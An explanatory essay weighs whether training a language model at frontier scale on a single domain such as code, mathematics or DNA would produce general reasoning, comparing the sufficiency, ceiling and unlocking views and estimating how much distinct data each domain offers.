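# Whether Training at Frontier Scale on One Domain's Data Would Produce General Reasoning

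## What is being asked, and what counts as one domain

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train a neural network on an enormous body of data, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The largest models learn from a wide range of sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers, news, program code and text in more than a hundred languages. The finished models write software, prove theorems and work through problems that do not appear in their training data.

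Such a model was trained on a large amount of data that was also highly varied, and it is hard to tell whether the amount or the variety gave it the ability to reason. A thought experiment can separate the two. Imagine a training run as large as today's largest, but with all the data drawn from one domain, meaning a body of data with a common subject or format, such as program code, mathematical text or DNA sequences. The question is whether the resulting model could reason about other things or only handle data from that domain.

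The question matters in practice because some proposals for safer AI would keep a system narrow by limiting its training data. That limit does little if a model can learn general reasoning from narrow data.

### How a model learns from data

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a typical training sequence. In pretraining, the model starts from freshly initialized weights and learns to predict the next token in passages of about 8,000 tokens. This stage takes most of the computing power.

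A token is the unit of data that a model reads and predicts. In text it is often a word or part of one, and in genome models it can be a single nucleotide, one letter of DNA. The same number of tokens can hold different amounts of data in different domains, which matters when comparing training runs. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the average token size for the Chinese model Qwen3.8. It was 4.4 bytes for English web text (a byte is roughly one English character), 3.5 for code from GitHub and 3.3 for mathematical text. A trillion tokens of code therefore hold about a fifth less text than a trillion tokens of English web pages. The difference is much larger for DNA, because a single-nucleotide token carries at most two bits, or a quarter of a byte.

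At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave the token that actually came next probability *p*, its penalty is −log₂ *p*, which is one bit when *p* is a half and about ten bits when *p* is one in a thousand. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. This favors reasoning only where it helps predict the next token, so whether a model learns to reason depends a good deal on the data.

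Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and the amount varies widely. When the AI company Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in 2026, it showed a 96-step fine-tuning job that took about 27 minutes and pushed the model towards answers without the letter "e". The largest K2-Horizon model went through 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning on demonstrations, but even that was only about 2% of the 15.1 trillion tokens in its pretraining.

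Training from scratch means starting from random weights. Many models with "code" in their names were not trained this way. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), a report on another code model, gives the origins of several. Meta built CodeLlama on top of Llama 2, a general model, so any skill CodeLlama shows outside programming may come from Llama 2's general text. DeepSeek-Coder was trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, but 13% of those were ordinary English and Chinese.

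### What frontier scale means

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports pretraining on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes a larger 2025 total from Meta, about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which was trained on images as well as text.

Several developers disclosed totals of a similar size in 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, all from human sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 and 33 trillion for DeepSeek-AI's two models, and *LongCat-2.0* reports more than 35 trillion for Meituan's. Thinking Machines reported the highest figure, 45 trillion for Inkling, which includes text, images, audio and video. Some recent models used much less. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion.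 Frontier scale refers to the largest runs, and those with a published total used between 30 and 45 trillion tokens. The true maximum may be higher, because many developers don't publish a total. Zhang and colleagues could find none for Qwen3.8 or MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, two recent Chinese models.

ByteDance's code model, Seed-Coder, was trained on 6 trillion tokens, a sixth of Qwen3's total. The gap to the frontier is larger in compute than in tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for every weight active on that token. Seed-Coder has 8.2 billion weights, all active. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model activates 49 billion per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so by this estimate its training took roughly 33 times as much compute as Seed-Coder's.

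All these totals count tokens processed. A developer can train a model on the same text more than once, so a total is a poor measure of how much distinct data was used.

### Three tests of general reasoning

A model trained only on code could have "general reasoning" in one sense and lack it in another, so it helps to define three tests, from the least demanding to the most.

Rule induction asks a model to infer a new rule from examples in its prompt and apply it. The weights do not change; whatever happens, happens while the model reads. For a model that knows only code, the prompt might be:

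```
f([4, 9])       == [9, 4, 2]
f([7, 1, 5])    == [5, 1, 7, 3]
f([6])          == [6, 1]
f([2, 2, 8, 3]) ==
```

The rule is to reverse the list and then append its length, so the right continuation is `[3, 8, 2, 2, 4]`. This is the weakest test because the problem can stay in the format of the training data. The test also needs a rule the model is unlikely to have seen, since otherwise a correct answer may come from recall.

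In a test of quick adaptation, researchers train the finished model further on another domain and measure how fast it learns. For example, they might train the code model and a randomly initialized network of identical design on the same English hospital case reports. If the code model reaches a certain prediction error after 1 billion tokens and the fresh network needs 10 billion, then training on code helped the model learn the medical text. Researchers use "transfer" or "spillover" to mean improvement in one domain caused by training on another. The result is a ratio, so there is no natural pass mark, and it does not show what carried over. That could be something close to reasoning, or a simpler skill such as looking back through a passage for the last mention of a name.

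Most people mean direct performance when they ask whether a chatbot can reason. The model gets an unfamiliar problem from another domain, in ordinary language, and must solve it with no further training. For example, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev share two tents, two to a tent. Ana refuses to share with Ben, and Cara insists on sharing with him. Who sleeps in Ana's tent? The answer is Dev, and the question supplies everything needed to reach it except a knowledge of English. If a code-only model fails, it may therefore have been unable to draw the inference or unable to read the sentence.

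### Reasoning and knowledge

A model trained only on code would probably fail to name the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War. That failure would not be evidence about its reasoning, because the Peace of Westphalia is a fact that the model can't deduce from a corpus that never mentions it. A fair test of reasoning includes the necessary facts in the question, as the tent puzzle does, so the model only has to work out what follows from them.

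Knowledge and reasoning can also vary separately in general models. *DeepSeek-V4* compares a model of 1.6 trillion weights with one of 284 billion, trained on nearly the same number of tokens. The smaller model does worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to its size, but reaches comparable results on reasoning tasks when allowed to generate more intermediate text before answering. Storing facts seems to depend more on the number of weights than working through a problem does.

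Knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate, though. A doctor who reasons from symptoms to a diagnosis uses knowledge at every step, and many standard tests mix the two. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, separate them more carefully than most, scoring general knowledge, professional knowledge and "comprehensive reasoning" as distinct abilities. Yet their reasoning category includes PIQA, a set of questions about how to do everyday physical tasks. A model trained only on programs could do badly on PIQA just because it lacked knowledge of everyday objects. Researchers should therefore check whether a one-domain model lacked the knowledge a test requires before they count a low score against its reasoning.

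Developers' training schedules cannot settle the question either. The Qwen Team first trained Qwen3 on more than 30 trillion tokens in a general stage, then on about 5 trillion in a "reasoning stage" richer in science, mathematics and code. Whatever the second stage contributed therefore built on broad training.

### Strict and loose domains

It remains to say what "only code" means. Here is a short Python program as a programmer might leave it:

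```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    """Return the fee, in dollars, for an overdue library book.

    The first three days are free. After that the library
    charges 25 cents a day, up to a limit of 10 dollars.
    """
    # Days inside the grace period cost nothing.
    chargeable = max(0, days_late - 3)
    # A fee above the price of a paperback would annoy people.
    return min(10.00, 0.25 * chargeable)
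```

And here is the same program without its comments and documentation:

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    chargeable = max(0, days_late - 3)
    return min(10.00, 0.25 * chargeable)
```

Both versions compute the same fee, but they are quite different as training data. The longer one states a word problem in English and then solves it in Python, so a model that learns to predict the code from the description is training on a task very close to the direct performance test. The model also learns that libraries lend books, that they forgive short delays, and that people resent large fines. The shorter version contains only arithmetic and a few suggestive names.

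A strict code corpus holds only the second kind of text, while a loose one also holds the first and usually adds manuals, tutorials and forum answers in which someone explains why a program does not work. Zhao and colleagues limit their "Code" category to standalone executable functions, scripts and program segments, from which they remove comments and explanations. They put notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other mixtures of program and prose in a separate category, "Code-NL", for code with natural language. They point out that earlier studies treated code as a single category, so a reader cannot tell whether an effect came from the programs or from the prose around them. Seed-Coder's corpus is loose by this standard, since it includes web pages about code and programmers' notes on their changes.

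So two people can disagree about "code-only" training just because they have different corpora in mind. A model trained on loose code might solve the tent puzzle because it had read many explanations in English. The same success from a model trained on strict code would be far more surprising, because it would have had almost no chance to learn the language the question is written in. For a strict corpus, rule induction and quick adaptation are more informative tests than the tent puzzle.

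Even strict code contains some English, such as the name `late_fee` and the words `return`, `min` and `max`. Renaming every variable to a meaningless letter would remove more of it, but hardly any programmer would call the result natural code. Strictness is therefore a matter of degree, and it varies by domain. Mathematics ranges from textbooks, which are mostly prose, to proofs written in a formal language for a computer to check, while raw DNA contains no human language.

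The strict corpus is the right one for the scientific question of what structure alone can teach. The loose one is more useful for predicting what a company trying to build the best possible programming model would end up with, because such a company would have little reason to remove the comments.

### What evidence there is

No published run combines one strictly defined domain with today's frontier scale. The evidence is indirect, and it comes in several kinds:

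- Code models trained from scratch. These come closest in scale, but their corpora are mostly loose.
- Models trained from scratch only on mathematics or only on programming problems. Here researchers have better control over the data, at a scale far below the frontier.
- Models trained first on data without human language, such as DNA, and then tested on rule induction or trained further on text. Prose cannot explain what they learn from the first stage, though the step from there to ordinary reasoning problems is a long one.
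- Experiments that take a domain out of a general mixture. Zhao and colleagues did this with a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, removing strict code and filling the gap with more of everything else. Such experiments measure what code adds to a broad education, and a model with no other education might behave differently.
- Research on data in general: estimates of how much learnable structure a dataset contains, and studies of how varied the training tasks must be before a model can solve new kinds of task. This work can suggest whether a ceiling is likely, but it has to be extrapolated a long way to reach a run of 30 trillion tokens.

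## Three answers and the strongest case for each

Since nobody has tried such a run, people who disagree about its outcome mostly disagree about how models learn. Their expectations fall into three groups. On the sufficiency view, a large enough model trained on one rich domain would learn to reason in general. On the ceiling view, the model's ability outside its domain would stop improving at some point, however much more it trained on the same kind of data. On the unlocking view, the model would learn reusable reasoning skills but could not apply them to other subjects until it had also learned some language and some facts.

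Few people hold any of these three answers without qualification, and most writers who come close to one were arguing about a different question.

### One rich domain is enough

The sufficiency view rests on four premises:

1. A model can predict complex data well only by learning the procedures that produced them.
2. Code and mathematics can express any procedure, so they give a model procedures of every kind to learn.
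3. A computer can check answers in both domains, so a model can keep practicing after it has used up the human examples.
4. Procedures learned this way also work on problems from other domains.

A small example shows why the first premise is plausible. Suppose a code corpus contains many tests of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. In one line, `assert gcd(252, 105) ==` is followed by 21. A model that had learned only how often each answer occurs would give 21 a probability of about 0.0014, for a penalty of about 9.5 bits. Memorizing the answers would be impractical, since there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Euclid's algorithm finds the answer in three steps: 252 divided by 105 leaves a remainder of 42, 105 divided by 42 leaves 21, and 42 divided by 21 leaves 0. A model that had learned the algorithm would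 incur almost no penalty, so training pushes the weights towards it. A real corpus contains an enormous number of such regularities, and people who hold the sufficiency view expect general procedures to be the most efficient way to predict them all.

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, give the premise a more general form. They consider whether the ability to infer rules from examples comes from special properties of human language, such as parallel phrasing, or whether a large enough model would gain it by learning to predict any sufficiently structured data. In support of the second hypothesis, they found that Evo 2, a large model trained mainly on DNA, could infer rules from examples in its prompt. With only one example, however, it did worse than always guessing the most common output.

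Critics mainly reject the fourth premise. A model could learn a million algorithms like Euclid's and still have no procedure for working out what someone meant by a vague remark. The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Programmers can express any procedure in code, but a training corpus contains only the procedures they have written, and public code includes many login forms but very few simulations of a jury weighing testimony.

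### Szegedy's argument from mathematics

The most developed case for starting from one domain is Christian Szegedy's *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written when Szegedy was a researcher at Google. In the published abstract, Szegedy promises general-purpose reasoning "in all domains of mathematics and computer science". Szegedy went further in the 2019 draft of the paper, predicting that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade and that the best chance of getting there was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

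Szegedy uses "mathematics" to cover anything that someone can specify precisely, including the behavior of a computer chip or the consequences of a physical model. In the draft he adds that essentially every mathematical statement translates into a question about whether some computer program ever stops. Roughly, the program goes through all possible proofs in order and stops when it finds a proof of the statement, so it stops exactly when a proof exists. If mathematical reasoning is reasoning about anything formal, then a system that could learn virtually any area of mathematics could probably learn any science once somebody had formalized it.

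In practice, mathematicians have put only a tiny part of their subject into a form a computer can check, and adding more takes a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Szegedy therefore proposed "autoformalization", in which a system reads ordinary papers and textbooks, translates them into formal statements and tries to prove those statements. Translation and proving should improve each other, because a system that reasons better can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, and translating better gives it more material to reason about.

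Szegedy therefore supports only part of the sufficiency view. His system learns from mathematical prose, and he expected it to benefit from language models that others had trained on vast amounts of general text. His claim about other sciences also applies only once someone has formalized them, which is often the hard part. A doctor, for example, has to decide which details of a patient's story matter and how far to trust them before having any premises to reason from.

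Szegedy also had doubts about transfer within mathematics. He was encouraged by the success of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had mastered go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. But he pointed out that every go player must be able to answer every other player's moves, so they all learn much the same things. Mathematics, by contrast, is a collection of loosely connected fields, each with its own style of argument. One of the four ways he thought his system might fail was that it would formalize large parts of one field but never cross into the next. If transfer can fail between two branches of mathematics, it may also fail between mathematics and law.

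### Companies that start from code or mathematics

Several companies have presented code or mathematics as a route to general intelligence. They are declaring a belief, often to recruits and investors, so how they train their models is better evidence than what they say.

Harmonic, founded by Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, calls mathematics "the language of reasoning" in its launch statement. In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, Achim gave two reasons to expect mathematical skill to transfer. People who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative subjects, and models trained on a lot of code do better on tests of reasoning. Neither reason applies to training on a single domain, because mathematicians learned to talk and to deal with other people long before they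 learned algebra, and the models that benefited from code had usually been trained on a lot of other data too. The founders also disagreed about how widely the skill would transfer. Achim answered "We'll see" when Tenev said he thought even history essays were within reach.

Achim's argument about practice is stronger. A program that plays a board game against itself eventually reaches the best possible strategy and has nothing left to learn, whereas mathematics always has harder problems. Harmonic's system attempts proofs in Lean, a programming language that can check them, and learns from the results. Achim admitted that Lean shows whether a proof is correct but not whether a failed attempt came close. Even so, the method works well within mathematics. *Aristotle* (2025) reported formal solutions to five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal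 performance.

Aristotle, though, began as a pretrained large language model, so it did not start from mathematics alone. The Harmonic Team trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The system also sketches its proofs in ordinary language before it formalizes them. Early in training, the team had to force the model to write informal comments beside its formal steps. Later the model kept writing them under reinforcement learning alone, and the team took this as confirmation that informal reasoning helps the formal search.

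The coding company poolside makes a similar claim for software. In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Jason Warner and Eiso Kant call mastering software development the fastest path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what human intelligence can do. They reason that a long software project takes planning, a model of the world and the ability to weigh alternatives. They plan to help programmers first, then let anyone build software, and finally extend the same abilities to all other fields. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the belief and calls code the most general medium for expressing and checking solutions to structured problems.

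Yet poolside trained its two Laguna models from scratch, at frontier scale, on more than 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code and synthetic data. It could therefore have tried code alone, but it chose a mixture. This suggests that poolside saw no reason to rely on code alone, but it is far from proof that code alone would fail, because a company that sells coding assistants needs a model that understands requests in English.

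Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) proposes first building a superintelligent coding system, then using it as a blueprint for every other kind of computer work. This plan also starts with a large language model and improves it through reinforcement learning. According to Lightspeed, one of Reflection AI's investors, the company has since moved on to models for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks (jobs that a model carries out over many steps).

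These companies, then, are betting that code or mathematics is the best skill to perfect *after* broad training. They could be right even if a model trained on strict code could not reason about anything else.

### Narrow data impose a ceiling

The ceiling view also has four premises:

1. Training changes a model only in ways that lower its average penalty on the training data.
2. Many different models have the same penalty on one domain's data and behave differently everywhere else.
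3. Nothing in the training process favors the ones that reason well elsewhere.
4. More data from the same domain add no information about what to do outside it.

The second premise is a matter of simple mathematics. Write *c* for a context, meaning everything the model has read so far, and *t* for the token that comes next. Let *P* be the probabilities in the training domain and *p* the model's own predictions. The average penalty, or loss, is

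*L* = − Σ *P*(*c*) Σ *P*(*t* | *c*) log₂ *p*(*t* | *c*)

where the first sum runs over all contexts and the second over all tokens that could follow. If a context never occurs in the domain, *P*(*c*) is zero, and the model's predictions there drop out of the sum.

Suppose two models are trained on strict Python. One can find a greatest common divisor however the question is worded, while the other can do it only when the question is a Python function call and produces gibberish when asked in English. If the corpus contains no questions in English, the two models have exactly the same loss. A larger sample of Python would give a more accurate estimate of that loss but would not reveal the difference between the models.

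All this shows only that the loss leaves behavior outside the domain undetermined, not that the behavior will be bad, so critics of the ceiling view reject the third premise. A model uses the same weights for every context, so training on Python also changes what it does with an English sentence, even though no English sentence affects the loss. If training tends to find simple solutions, it may favor a procedure that works everywhere over one that needs an extra rule to limit where it applies. The DNA model is a modest example, since it solved some of the puzzles that Breslow and colleagues set without being trained on them.

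A defender of the ceiling can reply that genomes are full of repeats and recurring motifs. Picking up a pattern from nearby examples lowers the penalty on DNA, so the ability is useful inside the domain. That is a fair reply, but it complicates the view, because if a model keeps whatever abilities its domain rewards, the ceiling is higher for some skills than for others. Strict code rewards keeping track of variables, following nested conditions and carrying out long procedures, and a model trained on it might do all of these well on unfamiliar problems. Code offers much less training in judging which of two witnesses is lying, or in choosing between explanations when none of them quite fits.

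The closest published argument is in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026), which is about post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 did well on many tests that nobody had trained it for, given only a few examples in the prompt. Hassid and colleagues argue that developers have since returned to the older method of training models for particular kinds of task. When someone publishes a difficult benchmark, developers gather or generate large numbers of similar problems and train on them, and scores rise, often within about a year. Developers repeat this process for each new kind of task. Post-training now uses hundreds of billions of tokens, as many as GPT-3's entire pretraining. On this account, much of what appears to be general reasoning is a close fit to the kinds of problem that developers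 selected.

Their experiments lend some support to a ceiling, since models trained from scratch on only mathematics or only programming scored zero on problems in the other domain. But models with full general pretraining also scored close to zero after the same narrow training. A low score could therefore mean either that the model never learned the skill or that narrow training suppressed it.

Hassid and colleagues also do not claim that general ability is out of reach. They describe pretraining as critical and want developers to train models to "learn how to learn", which would make little sense if a model could only ever fit the distribution it was given. They warn against reading too much into benchmark scores. Concluding from this that a one-domain model has a permanent ceiling also requires assuming that pretraining on 30 trillion tokens of code would behave like fine-tuning on a set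 of competition problems, but a code corpus of that size would be far more varied.

### Reasoning skills transfer once something unlocks them

Someone who holds the unlocking view would argue as follows:

1. Solving a problem takes some general operations, such as tracking what each name stands for and applying rules in order, together with the language and facts in which the problem is stated.
2. A rich domain is enough to teach the operations.
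3. It cannot teach language or facts that it does not contain.
4. A modest amount of outside data is enough to connect the two.

The puzzle about the two tents makes a good illustration. In strict code it might look like this:

```python
def valid(t):
    return (t["a"] != t["b"]
            and t["c"] == t["b"]
            and sorted(t.values()) == [0, 0, 1, 1])

assert valid({"a": 0, "d":
```

The letters stand for Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, and the numbers for the two tents. The only continuation that can pass the test is 0, which puts Dev in Ana's tent. A code-only model that reliably predicts the correct continuation on puzzles it has not seen can draw the inference, so if it fails on the English version, it fails because it doesn't know English.

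A related idea is the "cognitive core", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used in 2025 for a small model that keeps its problem-solving ability but drops most of its stored facts and looks them up when needed. DeepSeek-AI's comparison of its two models suggests that this separation is at least partly possible, because the smaller one lost more knowledge than reasoning. But Karpathy's idea concerns how much stored knowledge a model can do without, and it does not imply that training on one domain could produce the core.

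Szegedy comes closer to the unlocking view when he considers leaving natural language out of his system. He grants that this would make a formal reasoner simpler to build, and his three objections leave open that it might reason very well but be of little use. Researchers would need a wide range of formalized statements to train and test it. It might develop its own web of definitions, an "alien mathematics" that people would struggle to decipher. Every new application would require someone to formalize the whole subject by hand.

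His design also shows how language and reasoning could be connected. One network turns formal statements into lists of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar lists. A second network reads a page of ordinary mathematics and predicts the list for its formal translation. Starting from theorems it has already proved, the system then searches for new ones whose lists are close to the prediction. When it finds a good match that is not trivially true, the page and the theorem become a new training example for the second network. The system could therefore learn to read mathematics without many human translations.

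Hassid and colleagues offer a hint about how much outside data a one-domain model would need. Before the narrow training, they trained their models on about 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of a normal pretraining run. In most cases, this shrank the gap to fully pretrained models by 25 to 84%. They suspect that the text supplied basic language and better starting weights. But the general text came first, and they measured the gain on the same kind of problem that the models then trained on. To test the unlocking view, researchers would need to train a model on one domain first, then on a little general text, and then measure its performance on a different kind of problem.

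Critics dispute the first and fourth premises, often together. Learning English may itself involve learning to reason, because nobody fully understands "unless", "probably" or "even though" without knowing what follows from a sentence that contains them. If so, a model may be learning a skill from the text that seems to unlock it. Szegedy's own view gives the critics some support, because he expected that training one system to both reason and formalize would be easier than training a system for either task alone.

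Wang, Zinov and colleagues at Poolside go further. In a later post, also called *poolside's journey to AGI*, they describe software engineering as a proxy for general intelligence but write that human language "holds the key to unlocking generalization and reasoning". They argue that language packs experience into a few symbols, which forces a learner to build rich internal models of objects and causes, and that its grammar gives practice in tracking long-range connections and nesting one idea inside another. They expect a model with those skills to need much less data to learn about images or physical movement. They therefore believe strongly in transfer that starts from language, but they do not explain why code, which is also full of nesting and long-range connections, could not play the same part.

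Another weakness of the unlocking view is that it can be stretched to fit almost any result. If a code-only model fails a test in English, defenders of the view can always say that the model needed a little more text. To make the view testable, they would have to say in advance how much text should be enough. They would also have to compare the model with a fresh network trained on the same text, to show that the code had contributed anything.

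### Where the answers part

The three views make different predictions about a model trained on more than 30 trillion tokens of strict code.

| View | Rule induction | Quick adaptation | Direct performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Succeeds, even with unfamiliar kinds of rule | Learns other domains much faster than a fresh network | Succeeds, using the English left in names and error messages |
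| Ceiling | Succeeds only with rules like those common in code | Gains little beyond simple skills such as copying | Fails, and more code does not help |
| Unlocking | Succeeds, even with unfamiliar kinds of rule | Learns other domains much faster than a fresh network | Fails until the model has read a modest amount of other text |

The sufficiency and unlocking views differ only on direct performance. With a loose corpus, they barely differ even there. With DNA, anyone could claim at most success on the other two tests. Four disagreements underlie the predictions.

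**Whether one domain has enough data.** The sufficiency view requires enough data from one domain to last the whole training run. Achim described formal mathematics as short of data compared with most of AI, and Harmonic addresses the shortage by having its system generate proofs. Warner and Kant suspect that all training data will eventually be synthetic. But generated problems are useful only if they keep teaching the model something new, and Szegedy wrote in 2019 that nobody knew how to steer an automatic search towards interesting theorems. The argument for a ceiling does not depend on the supply of data being limited.

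**Whether what the model learns is reusable.** A model could lower its loss by learning a few general procedures or a vast number of narrow ones, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. One recent measure, epiplexity, estimates how much structure a model with limited compute can learn from a dataset. A high estimate would support the sufficiency and unlocking views, but someone who holds the ceiling view could still reply that the structure is useless in other domains.

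**Whether scale can replace variety.** Warner and Kant believe that more compute and data solve a large share of problems. Up to a point, a bigger corpus is also more varied. If one program in a billion simulates a courtroom, a corpus of a hundred million programs will probably contain none, and a corpus of ten billion will contain about ten. The ceiling view is right only if adding programs stops adding variety beyond some size, and if ten courtroom programs teach very little about courtrooms.

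**How much outside data it takes to unlock transfer.** This disagreement could in principle be settled by measuring a ratio like the one from the quick adaptation test. The ratio is the amount of general text the one-domain model needs to reach a given score on a reasoning test, divided by the amount a fresh network needs. It should be close to zero if the sufficiency view is right and close to one if the ceiling view is right. The unlocking view is worth holding only if the ratio is small, perhaps a hundredth, and the text the one-domain model needs is far too little, by itself, to teach a fresh network to reason.

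## Whether one domain holds enough data for a frontier-scale run

A frontier-scale run on one domain would need 30 trillion tokens or more from that domain. Public code and public mathematics contain far less distinct text than that. A developer can make up for a small corpus by training on it many times or by generating new data. Researchers have measured how well both methods work, but only on models much smaller than frontier models.

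### How much data a model needs

The usual starting point is a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to their own training runs in 2022. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, write it as

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *L* is the model's loss on text it has not seen, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens, with no text repeated. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and corpus, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

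Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade one against the other. Hoffmann's team concluded that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, which developers took as a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The team's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a similar budget because it had trained on four times as much data.

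That rule comes from models trained on prose. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to code alone, using 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion weights, trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens. It then compared three models trained with the same, larger compute budget. The loss was 0.2568 with 20 tokens per weight, 0.2538 with 150, and 0.2585 with 424. These losses differ by only 1 or 2%, but the best of the three ratios was more than seven times the rule for prose, and the fitted curves predict an even wider gap between the best ratios for code and prose at larger budgets.

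Luo and colleagues attribute this to the repetitiveness of code. A model learns the syntax and common idioms early, then has to read many tokens to encounter a new kind of program. This makes a shortage of code more serious. At 150 tokens per weight, 1 trillion distinct tokens of code can train a model with just under 7 billion weights without repeating data, whereas the same amount of prose could train one with 50 billion. The researchers suspect that scarce data is the main reason most code models are small.

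Their models were too small to show how low the loss could go with unlimited code. Hoffmann's formula, fitted to their runs, predicts that no amount of data would bring it below about 0.22. A more flexible formula called Farseer fits the same runs slightly better and puts that floor at zero. A floor of zero would mean that a model could predict every name a programmer was about to choose, so it is probably a product of the curve-fitting.

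### How much distinct data each domain has

Three large public code corpora each hold roughly 1 trillion tokens. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* team ended up with about 1 trillion unique tokens of GitHub code in 89 programming languages. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) puts The Stack v2, the largest open code dataset, at around 900 billion. Luo and colleagues used OpenCoder's corpus, which held about 1.2 trillion tokens before they cut it down to balance the languages. These totals can't be added together because all three corpora come largely from the same public repositories. The Stack v2 also includes documentation and discussions of bugs.

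GitHub itself is far bigger. *Seed-Coder* reports that preprocessing removed about 98% of the raw volume. The team deleted exact and near copies, first of whole repositories and then of single files, and threw out files with syntax errors. A quality filter then dropped roughly the worst tenth of the remainder. This suggests that the raw collection held something like 50 trillion tokens, enough for a frontier run. But if most of the discarded material was copies, training on it would amount to repeating the same trillion tokens, with the most-copied files repeated most. Companies also hold much private code, and a developer with access to enough of it could do better than these figures suggest.

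Mathematics is scarcer. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of 371.6 billion tokens, which it describes as the largest open collection in English. Web pages supply 279 billion of these, program code 28.1 billion, and synthetic text, which language models wrote or rewrote, 64.5 billion. The highest-quality part of the web material is only 15.1 billion tokens. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes another open corpus of 133 billion tokens, but the two overlap heavily because both projects searched roughly the same hundred snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Further cleaning reduces the supply. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) lists a refined version of MegaMath's main web portion at 176 billion tokens, down from 264 billion. According to *MegaMath*, the developers of Qwen2.5-Math have a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, which no open dataset matches.

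Nearly all of this is mathematics explained in prose, so it defines the domain more loosely than the standard used for code. A corpus of only formal proofs would be much smaller.

DNA is the one domain with enough tokens. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes OpenGenome2, a dataset of more than 8.8 trillion nucleotides with redundant sequences removed. The larger Evo 2 model trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, or about one pass through the dataset. GenBank, the public archive of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), grew from 31 trillion bases in April 2024 (NCBI, *GenBank release 260*, 2024) to over 60 trillion by October 2026 (NCBI news page, *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System*, 2026). Much of that is redundant, since many entries come from closely related organisms.

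Token counts overstate the size of DNA datasets because each nucleotide carries little information. OpenGenome2 fits into 2.2 terabytes, while a trillion tokens of code take up about 3.5 terabytes as plain text. But code compresses much better than DNA.

### What repeated data are worth

When data run short, a developer can make several passes over the same corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues adapted Hoffmann's formula to this case by replacing *D* with an effective amount of data, *D*′:

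*D*′ = *U* + *U* · *R*\* · (1 − exp(−*R* / *R*\*))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The formula is derived by assuming that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The values of the repeats then form a geometric series, and the exponential closely approximates its sum. The constant *R*\* sets how fast the value falls. The team's fit gave 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

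Suppose a developer makes 36 passes over 1 trillion tokens of code, to match the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3. Then *R* is 35, *R*/*R*\* is 2.27 and exp(−2.27) is about 0.103. In trillions of tokens,

*D*′ = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − 0.103) ≈ 14.8

The model processes 36 trillion tokens by making 36 passes over 1 trillion, and benefits about as much as it would from 15 trillion fresh ones. The first four passes process 4 trillion tokens and are worth 3.7 trillion fresh ones, while the thirty-sixth pass adds about 0.1 trillion. No number of passes could bring the total above 16.4 trillion.

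The same calculation for the other two domains gives very different results:

| Corpus | Distinct tokens | Passes needed for 36 trillion | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (*Seed-Coder*'s GitHub data) | 1 trillion | 36 | 14.8 trillion |
| Mathematics (MegaMath) | 0.37 trillion | 97 | 6.1 trillion |
| DNA (OpenGenome2) | 8.8 trillion | 4 | 33 trillion |

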